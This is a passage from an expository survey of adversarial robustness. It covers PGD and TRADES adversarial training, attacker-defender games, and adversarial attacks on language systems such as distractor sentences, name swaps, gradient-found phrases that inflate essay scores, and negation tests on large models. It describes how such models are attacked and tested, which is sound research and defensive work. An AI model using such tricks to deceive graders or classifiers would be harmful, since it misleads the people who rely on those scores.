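Deep networks break some of these conditions. Rectified linear units have a kink at zero, where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. The MIT researchers replied that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the network at least improves against attacks from that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the attack stops well short of the maximum, and notes that people usually stop early to save time. According to *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*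 (2020), compactness can also fail if the attacker chooses a probability distribution over changes instead of a single change.

A subtler problem arises when several attacks tie for the highest loss. The MIT paper concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst-case attack lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample.

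An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has two weights, and two attacks tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) under the first attack and (1, −2) under the second. Training on the first attack alone moves the weights in the direction (−1, −2). The loss under the first attack falls at a rate of 5, but the loss under the second rises at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the step. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and moving in the direction (−1, 0) lowers both losses.

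A more general form of the theorem allows for ties between the strongest attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states it for losses that are convex in the weights, which deep networks' losses are not. When attacks tie, the maximum loss has a set of possible gradients, namely all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied attacks. Latorre and colleagues' remedy follows the same idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as making several adversarial examples and searching for the best combination of their gradients.

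On CIFAR-10 this raised robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks that combine rectified linear units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental.

### The first results

On MNIST, the MIT network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's value, on a scale of 0 to 1. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD attack. With 100 steps and 20 random starts for each digit, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

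Photographs were harder to defend. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same network with ordinary training scored 95.2% and 3.5%. The 45.8% was the best result of its time, and later methods have gone well beyond it.

Network size also mattered. A narrower CIFAR-10 network reached only 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under attack. Very small MNIST networks were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained with PGD they learned to give the same answer for every digit. The researchers' explanation is that a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around the data points, not just the points themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary.

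The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel darker than some threshold, so small changes to dark pixels disappear. This works well for the digits, which are nearly black and white, but not for photographs full of intermediate shades. Even for the digits, when the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

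### TRADES

The MIT objective trains only on altered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated two goals that it combines. They split the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) into

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

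minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The left-hand term is ordinary training on the clean image. The other compares the network's output on the altered image x′ with its own output on the clean one, without using the correct label. Lowering this term pushes the boundary away from the data. The number 1/λ sets how much it counts.

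The training attack is PGD with a different objective, which is to find the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). It has to start from a slightly shifted image because the two outputs are identical at x′ = x, so the gradient there is zero and the attack would never move.

Raising 1/λ trades clean accuracy for robustness. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
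|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A larger network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 6 reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under attack. In the same comparison, the MIT network scored 87.3% and 47.0%, so TRADES was 9.6 points more accurate under attack and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy under attack only to 56.4%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

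To show that natural and robust error can conflict, Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line divided into stripes of width ε, which alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because a permitted change can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that gives one answer everywhere has an error of 50% on both measures. As 1/λ grows, TRADES moves from the perfect classifier to the constant one. But the permitted changes in this example also alter the true class, so the constant classifier has a lower robust error only because it is over-stable and keeps the same answer when the true class changes.

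### A game with two classifiers and two attacks

All these methods produce one fixed classifier. A small game shows when a defender can do better by choosing at random. The defender has classifiers A and B, the attacker has attacks L and R, and the table gives the accuracy that remains:

| | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier A** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Classifier B** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the defender commits to A, the attacker will choose R and the defender will keep 0.3. Committing to B is better, because the attacker will then choose L and the defender will keep 0.4.

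If the defender uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the average accuracy is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p against L, and 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p against R. Both equal 0.6 at p = 0.4, so a defender who uses A 40% of the time has an average accuracy of 0.6 against either attack. The attacker can hold the defender to 0.6 by choosing L and R with equal probability, so this pair of random strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

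The defender loses nothing if the attacker knows that p is 0.4, since both attacks do equally well against that mixture. The gain from mixing disappears if the attacker also sees which classifier the defender has drawn. The attacker then uses R against A and L against B, and the average accuracy is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.4 from always using B. A defender who draws once and then runs the same classifier for months gives the attacker plenty of time to find out which one it is.

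The table also assumes that the attacker can use only L and R. If a third attack reduced both classifiers' accuracy to 0.35, no mixture of the classifiers could guarantee higher accuracy. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so such an attack is a real possibility.

### Best responses that never settle

If both players in this game take turns and choose without randomness, they keep repeating the same cycle of choices, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. The defender picks A, the attacker answers with R, the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to L, and the defender returns to A.

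Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that having the attacker and defender take turns can fail even when a stable pair of strategies exists. They study a linear classifier whose features are independent within each class. A feature averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and they call it non-robust if the attacker's limit ε is at least μ.

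Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.3 against the correct class, so the positive class averages −0.2. A classifier retrained on these examples gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, raising the positive class's average to +0.4, and the next classifier returns to a positive weight. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge.

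At the stable solution, the classifier gives the feature no weight. In the example, the attacker can shift the averages by 0.1 instead of 0.3, so that both classes average zero and a linear classifier gains nothing by using the feature. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of their game leads to this classifier.

The result is a warning about one training procedure more than about the min-max objective. In the proof, the defender retrains completely on each set of adversarial examples before the attacker responds. Minimising the objective directly, by substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss, does produce the robust classifier. PGD training of deep networks is closer to this second method, because it usually makes new adversarial examples after every small change to the weights.

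### Randomised defences and secrecy

Pinot and colleagues (2020) found no equilibrium when attacker and classifier are both deterministic. Balcan and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own result to how the attacker behaves in that game, where it leaves an input alone if changing it would not change the prediction. In the example above, that attacker would stop shifting a feature that the classifier ignores. The feature would become informative again, the defender would gain by using it, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

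The same thing happens in the two-by-two game, where only random choices give an equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved that the full adversarial-examples game always has at least approximate equilibria when both players can randomise. Like the 0.6 in the small game, the defender's guarantee is an average over random draws that the attacker cannot see.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measured the value of secrecy. In its basic game, the defender runs either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker chooses one of the same two types to prepare the attack. On CIFAR-10, both players do best by always choosing a defended model, and the attack lowers the defender's accuracy by 29.5 points. Because the defender's best choice is fixed, an attacker in a zero-sum game gains nothing by learning it.

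On ImageNet, both sides choose at random at equilibrium. The defender runs the undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker prepares attacks on an undefended model 5.3% of the time, and the average loss is 36.1 points. Knowing which model is running does help the attacker here.

In a related game, people alter their own data to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan. One step of a proof in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows how randomness can discourage them. Acceptance is worth +1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant facing one known classifier will make an effort worth up to 2 units to be accepted. If the system instead picks one of two classifiers with equal chance, and both would reject the applicant, a change that satisfies only one raises the expected value from −1 to 0, which justifies at most 1 unit of effort. A change that satisfies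 both still justifies up to 2 units, so randomness helps little if one easy change does so.

### Why the players should not share a loss

The entries in the two-by-two table are accuracies, but PGD and the defender both optimize a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the number of errors. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a suitable objective for the defender but a misleading one for the attacker. The surrogate loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender forces the error down by lowering it, but the attacker may raise it without raising the error.

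Suppose an attacker can change an image from a ten-class problem in one of two ways, with numbers that follow the pattern of their example. The first change spreads the probability almost evenly, with 0.11 for the correct class and less for each of the others. The network still classifies the image correctly, but the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. The second change gives 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one, so the network misclassifies the image, yet the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

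The same mistake could affect the two-by-two game. Suppose attack L makes classifier A unsure about almost every image but fools it on only 10%, while R fools it on 70% by a narrow margin. L may still produce the higher cross-entropy. An attacker using that measure would then choose L, and the defender would record an accuracy of 0.9 when the true worst case is 0.3.

Robey and colleagues therefore give each player a separate objective. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin,

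f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ,

which is the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y. The margin is positive exactly when the network prefers class j to the correct answer. The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the maximisation is exact, it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, though on deep networks gradient steps can still miss it.

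On CIFAR-10, this attack matched AutoAttack, the set of attacks that has been the standard test since 2020. Training with it gave about as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls as training continues. However, it requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

### Are the rules realistic?

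Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers rarely keep to a small ε. An attacker who is free to choose which picture to send can look for an unaltered one that the network already gets wrong. Adversarial training made such pictures easier to find in the MIT researchers' CIFAR-10 tests, where the network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. The accuracy of their MNIST network also drops sharply soon after ε passes the 0.3 used in training.

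Carlini and colleagues defend small changes as a minimum standard. Another reply is that the min-max objective does not require a small ε. The defender can permit any set of changes that can be described and searched, and the MIT researchers called for better measures of similarity between images. Later work on chatbots uses one language model to attack another with no ε. Attacks on images still need some limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range of pixel values can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

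The spam games suggest a more realistic kind of limit, because they penalize changes instead of forbidding them. In the model of Brückner and Scheffer, when the penalty was small, the sender added about 15 words to the average spam message and deleted about 18, but made only one or two changes of each kind to legitimate mail. This is realistic, since most legitimate senders have no reason to disguise what they write. However, the defender has to know the attacker's penalty for each change. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, although a rough guess may be possible.

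In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train against a weaker opponent. They aim to lower the chance that a change drawn at random from around an image fools the network. They sample several adversarial examples for each image and weight them by exp(−c·loss), where c is a positive constant, so that those with the highest loss count least. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get 88% and 12% of the weight, whereas the min-max objective would train only on the second. The method consistently improved resistance to random changes. The goal is sensible for a camera that has to cope with accidental noise, but the method gives less protection against someone who searches for the rare change that works.

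## From 2017: language systems that react too much or too little

An attacker can change each pixel in a picture of a cat by 8/255, and the picture will almost always still show a cat. Words don't allow such slight changes, because a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. The attacker has to swap, add or delete whole words, and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when adding "not" turns a request into a refusal.

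Language networks represent each word as a list of numbers called a word vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Words with similar vectors can still differ in meaning, so the distance between vectors is a poor perturbation budget. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) gives an example. "America" and "Canada" have very similar vectors, but swapping one for the other changes the meaning of a question. "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" mean the same thing, but the network represents them very differently. A limit on vector distance could therefore allow the first swap and forbid the second. Researchers had to use rules, dictionaries or human judgement to decide which edits preserve the meaning, and they also began to test edits that change it.

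### Adding a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang avoided paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They left the original text unchanged and added one sentence to the end. Their questions came from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase in the paragraph. F1 measures how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the right one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system of the time had an F1 score of 84.7, and people scored 91.2.

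Their main attack, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the nearest word by vector distance. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
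3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

The attack tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

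People's scores also dropped, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five attempts, and more attempts give people more chances to make a mistake. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the four models scored between 39.0 and 46.9.

The sentence did not have to make sense. Another attack, AddAny, started with ten random words and replaced them one at a time with whichever candidates lowered the model's performance most. Average F1 for the four models fell to 6.7. Words chosen to fool one model left it with an F1 of 7.6, but the other three still scored at least 54 on them. AddSent's grammatical sentences transferred much better between models.

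Researchers disagree about which failure these tests reveal. Jia and Liang call it over-stability, because the model treats a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) lists the same attack among tests of over-sensitivity, because the added sentence leaves the right answer unchanged. Both descriptions are accurate. The system is over-sensitive in that its answer changes when it should not, and this happens because it is over-stable when it compares the question with the added sentence.

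### Retraining on the distractors

Training on such sentences seemed to solve the problem. Jia and Liang ran the automatic steps of AddSent on every training question and retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on both the original and altered paragraphs. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary questions barely changed.

They then changed the attack by putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and taking the fake answers from a new list. The retrained model scored 39.2, and the original scored 34.3. Retraining had apparently taught the model to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Image networks trained on single-step attacks had failed in a similar way.

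### Edits that should and should not change a reply

Niu and Bansal tested the same dialogue systems for both failures. Their main data were a million technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, for which the dialogue systems had to write the next reply. They compared each reply with the one a person had given, using one F1 score for technical verbs such as "install" (activities) and another for technical nouns such as "root" (entities). The scores are low, partly because a support question has many reasonable replies and only the terms in one of them count as correct.

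Five kinds of edit to the input should leave the reply unchanged: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", replacing phrases with paraphrases from a database, rewriting whole sentences with a paraphrasing network, and adding grammatical errors. Negating a verb or replacing a word with its antonym should change the reply, for example when "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

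Ordinary training works for edits that preserve the meaning. Adding the altered message to the training data with the original reply teaches the system that the reply still fits.

With a negated message, this would teach the wrong lesson. Suppose someone writes "I want some coffee" and the recorded reply is an offer to bring it. The data contain no reply to "I don't want some coffee". Pairing the negated message with the recorded reply would train the system to bring coffee to people who have just refused it. Niu and Bansal therefore used the pair as an example of what to avoid, with the loss

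L = −log P(t | s) + α·max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where s is the original message, a is the altered one and t is the recorded reply. The left-hand term is ordinary training. The other, called a max-margin loss, is zero once the reply is sufficiently more likely after the original message than after the altered one. They set α to 1 and the margin M to 0.1, which requires the reply to be about 10.5% more likely after the original.

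For example, if log P(t | s) is −20 and log P(t | a) is −19.95, the system gives the reply a slightly higher probability after the negated message, and the penalty is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The penalty disappears when log P(t | a) falls to −20.1. The loss makes the old reply less likely but contains no information about what a good reply to the new message would be.

The table shows activity and entity F1 for VHRED, one of their systems. After ordinary training, VHRED had an activity F1 of 5.94 and an entity F1 of 3.52 on unaltered messages.

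| Edit to the test messages | Ordinary training | After training on that edit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 / 3.42 | 6.47 / 3.64 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 / 3.44 | 6.23 / 3.82 |
| Phrases replaced by paraphrases | 5.38 / 3.18 | 6.39 / 3.83 |
| Sentences rewritten by a network | 4.25 / 2.48 | 5.89 / 3.60 |
| Grammatical errors added | 5.60 / 3.09 | 5.93 / 3.67 |
| Negation added | 6.06 / 3.42 | 5.01 / 3.12 |
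| Antonym substituted | 5.85 / 3.56 | 5.43 / 3.43 |

In the last two rows, a lower score is better because the recorded reply no longer fits the message. Before the extra training, the system's replies matched the recorded one as well after a negated message as after the real one. A separate measure scored how similar in meaning the system's replies were before and after each edit, with 1 for identical. Negating a message changed the replies about as much as swapping neighbouring words, as in a typing mistake (0.69 and 0.71), and much less than rewording it (0.40).

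Training on all five meaning-preserving edits together also improved replies to unaltered messages, raising the scores from 5.94 and 3.52 to 6.74 and 3.97. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained system's replies in 49% of comparisons and the original's in 28%. Training on negation did not help VHRED in this way. It scored 6.07 and 3.46 on unaltered messages, and crowdworkers slightly preferred the original system. Negation training did help another system, trained partly by reinforcement learning, whose scores rose from 5.67 and 3.73 to 6.10 and 3.93.

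Changing how a system processes words can also help. Niu and Bansal built a version of VHRED that splits rare words into parts, such as "cakes" into "cake" and "s". Grammatical errors no longer lowered its scores significantly, even without adversarial training.

### A dialogue system that used only names

None of these edits affected DynoNet, a system for a game in which two programs each hold a private list of people and must find the one person on both lists. The programs can exchange messages or simply propose an entry. Suspecting that the programs hardly used the messages, Niu and Bansal made much larger changes.

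With normal messages, the programs succeeded in 94% of games. When random words replaced the messages, they still succeeded in 82%, because each proposal reveals something about the proposer's list. When the words were random but the names of schools, companies and other entities stayed in place, they succeeded in 95%. DynoNet used only the names, which is why it resisted negation and paraphrase. In a test of over-sensitivity, that resistance would have looked like robustness.

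### Questions reduced to a single word

How much of a question does a system need? Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, answered this by deleting words. They defined the importance of a word xᵢ as the confidence that the model loses without it,

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ),

where y is the model's original answer. A single gradient calculation approximates this for all the words at once. Their program removes the least important word, recalculates, and continues for as long as the model gives the same answer.

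On SQuAD, the questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. People scored 31.7 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones. When they had to choose between these shortened questions and ones shortened by random deletion, they were almost evenly split.

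In one sequence, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the program deleted "Broncos" first. The paragraph described where both teams practised, so nobody could have answered the question without that word, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the model to be unsure about such remnants. They maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ·Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

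where x̃ is a shortened input and H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The SQuAD questions then shrank only to 4.97 words, people scored 51.6 on them, and accuracy on full questions rose slightly. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length brought no improvement.

### Complete questions with the wrong names

Welbl and colleagues objected that nobody knows how a model should respond to "did", so they looked instead for complete questions that the text cannot answer. They used SQuAD2.0, a later version of the collection with over 43,000 unanswerable questions. Models trained on it learn to reply that there is no answer. They attacked BERT, a widely used language network from Google.

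Their program replaces names in a question with other names of the same type. It counts a replacement as a success only if the model gives the same answer with higher probability. BERT correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo", at 98% probability. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer at 99%.

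With up to 7,680 variants to try per question, the attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered. The researchers checked 100 successful attacks of this type by hand and judged 84% of them valid, so the success rate counting only valid questions is probably about 46%. Replacing other kinds of words could raise the success rate to 95%, but only 51% of those questions were valid.

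They tried two kinds of extra training that taught the model to respond "no answer" to altered questions. One used randomly altered questions and reduced the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%. The other searched for questions that fooled the current model and reduced the rate to 28.3%. With names that had not appeared in training, the rates were 20.7% and 23.8%, so the model had learned more than a list of names. This result is better than the one Jia and Liang got when they varied their distractor.

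Random noise had given image networks almost no protection, but randomly changing a name usually makes the question unanswerable, which is the case the model needs to learn.

The protection came with worse performance on answerable questions. After training on random changes, F1 on these questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while F1 on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7, so overall F1 stayed at 76.5. Part of the gain therefore came from declining to answer more often. Training on searched examples lowered F1 on answerable questions less, to 76.4.

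The training also helped when models could learn a shortcut from ordinary data. In one experiment, each training paragraph contained only one number, so a model could answer "How many...?" without reading the rest of the question. On test paragraphs with several numbers, ordinary training gave an F1 of 48.0, and adding altered questions raised it to 58.9.

### Fixing one failure and worsening the other

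A system that learns to ignore harmless changes may also learn to ignore important ones, as Tramèr and colleagues had found with images. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested this on text. One of their tasks, MNLI, gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They attacked BERT by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and by replacing a single word with an antonym, which usually should change it.

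| Training method | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T (synonyms that fool the model) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much less sensitive to synonyms and more likely to overlook antonyms. The effect was larger for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

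The choice of synonyms may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues took them from each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors. Jia and Liang had used GloVe neighbours for the opposite purpose, to change a question's meaning, for example by replacing ABC with NBC. A model that learns to treat all such neighbours as equivalent will sometimes learn to ignore a real difference in meaning.

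The trade-off does not always hold. A2T, which is closer to the adversarial training used for images, hardly changed the antonym results on MNLI. In recognising duplicate questions, it reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%, but slightly increased the rate on RoBERTa. With negation instead of antonyms, SAFER made the model worse on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MNLI. The antonym rates are also somewhat uncertain, because an antonym does not always change the right answer. For example, if a speaker calls the weather "bad" instead of "great" but still proposes going out, the conclusion about going out still follows.

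Their own method trains on both kinds of edit. The version in the table adds the penalty

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)),

where d is the distance between the network's internal representations of two inputs and m is a margin. It pulls the version with synonyms towards the original and pushes the version with an antonym away. Both attacks succeeded less often than after ordinary training, although SAFER remained much better against synonyms.

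Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried to correct both failures by adding knowledge from dictionaries. A reading system gives each candidate answer y a probability p(y). Their method multiplies this probability by exp(h(y)), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The number h(y) is positive if the names, dates and other words in the candidate's sentence match the question, and negative if they conflict with it.

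Suppose a text says that New York has been America's largest city since the 1790s and that Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. Asked about the 1780s, a model might give New York a probability of 0.6 and Philadelphia 0.4. If h is −1 for New York and +1 for Philadelphia, the corrected probabilities are about 0.17 and 0.83. The same dictionaries match "U.S." with "America", so a harmless rewording isn't penalized. Zhou and colleagues report that the correction made existing systems more robust to both kinds of edit, but it can only help with relationships that the dictionaries contain or that the added network learns.

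### Essay graders with both failures

A single model can have both faults for the same reason. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) examined three systems trained on high-school essays. They used integrated gradients to divide each score among the essay's words, then deleted the words with the smallest shares.

Removing 40% of the words from essays changed one system's scores by less than 1%. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 2% to 10%, depending on the system, and about half of the changes were increases. One essay's score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30 after it was cut to 40% of its words and then scrambled.

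Adding a few words could still have a large effect. Singla and colleagues used gradients to search for short phrases that would shift the score of any essay on a given question. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised every score, by half the scale on average. In the published table, which covers five of the questions, three-word phrases raised between 41% and 100% of the scores, depending on the question and the system.

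Two professional raters looked at samples of the altered essays. Both said the shuffled and shortened essays should score lower, and they often commented that they could not understand them. They recommended only a small reduction for essays with added phrases.

Singla and colleagues concluded that the systems treat an essay as a bag of words, registering which words are present but largely ignoring their order. Shuffling an essay doesn't change the bag, but adding three words that appeared mostly in top-scoring essays changes it a great deal.

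They proposed detecting the added phrases instead of retraining the graders. The phrases receive unusually large shares of the score, and a small network trained to spot this pattern was 94.3% accurate on average in a test where half the essays contained a phrase. For one question, the detector caught 99% of the altered essays but also flagged about 19% of the unaltered ones, so only 84% of the essays it flagged had been altered. If one essay in a hundred were altered, about 95% of the flagged essays would be false alarms. The detector could still help choose essays for a person to read.

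### People writing examples against a model

Rules and dictionaries produce only the edits their designers thought of. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to find other weaknesses. Each writer saw a short text and a target answer, and had to write a statement for which the target answer was correct but the model gave a different one. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked whether the target answer was correct.

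In one text, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model classed this statement as undetermined.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. Writers caused a confirmed error in 18.3% of attempts against the first model, 8.1% against the second and 8.6% against the third, which was also tested on new kinds of text. The average number of tries per text rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

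In 2019, BERT models trained only on older collections got 19.8% of the final test examples right, less than the 33% expected from guessing. Training on all three rounds raised this to 50.5%. The below-chance score is partly due to how the examples were selected. BERT scored zero on the first round because the test kept only examples that it had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same older data, got 47.6% of those first-round examples right.

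*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a public website where people could write examples against current models over many rounds. According to *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a later extension, some teams added prompts to encourage more natural and varied sentences, and others gave the writers a language model to help them.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) criticises this approach as slow and expensive, and notes that writers find only the weaknesses that fit their idea of how the model works. It proposes searching automatically for sentence pairs on which two language models disagree. At least one model must be wrong about each pair, and people are needed only to judge which. In red-teaming, a related method, one language model writes attacks on another. Developers also use it to test chatbots for misuse.

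### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) preferred to write test questions without using a model. They argue that if writers can see a model's mistakes, the test will drift towards that model's quirks. They asked the experts who design a test to make small changes to its questions that usually change the right answer. For instance, one original item pairs the claim that uniforms should be worn at school with an argument against it. Changing "worn" to "banned" turns the same argument into one in favour of the claim.

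The original question and its variants differ only slightly, so a shortcut that works for one will often fail for another. Gardner and colleagues score a model by its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets *every* item right. This is a demanding measure, since a model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be fully correct on only about 66% of sets of four.

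Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and the performance of leading models fell by up to 25%. One person could often write 1,000 items in about a week. Gardner and colleagues insist that contrast sets are not adversarial examples, which they define as changes that alter the model's answer but not the correct one. Under the wider definition that includes over-stability, the difference is that nobody chose these items because a model failed on them. Contrast sets can reveal a model's weaknesses, but a high score is little evidence that it has none, because the experts can't write every relevant variant.

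### Negation in current models

Much larger language models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid is a suitable answer to the second question. They started from six collections covering facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", which gave 105,048 examples.

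They tested eight models and looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly before negation. The models repeated their answer after negation in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

The test measures only over-stability, so a model that changed its answer whenever it saw the word "not" would get a perfect score, even if it also did so in sentences where "not" made no difference. Some of the repeated answers may also come from treating an odd question as the more likely one without "not", since few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, although the researchers removed questions they judged ambiguous.

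Models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident in them. Welbl and colleagues had found the reverse with changed names. BERT's average confidence was 72.9% on the questions they could attack and 83.8% on the others. However, their attack had to raise the model's confidence, which is harder when confidence is already high.

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internal components of four of the open models. Negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that represent the type of answer, and activates others that favour a particular alternative, such as Paris. A person would probably recall Madrid instead and use it to decide what to exclude. Removing the average effect of negation from one layer of a model restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

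This mechanism fails when the original answer has too much support to suppress, or when the favoured alternative is the original answer. A model that favours Paris would have particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?"

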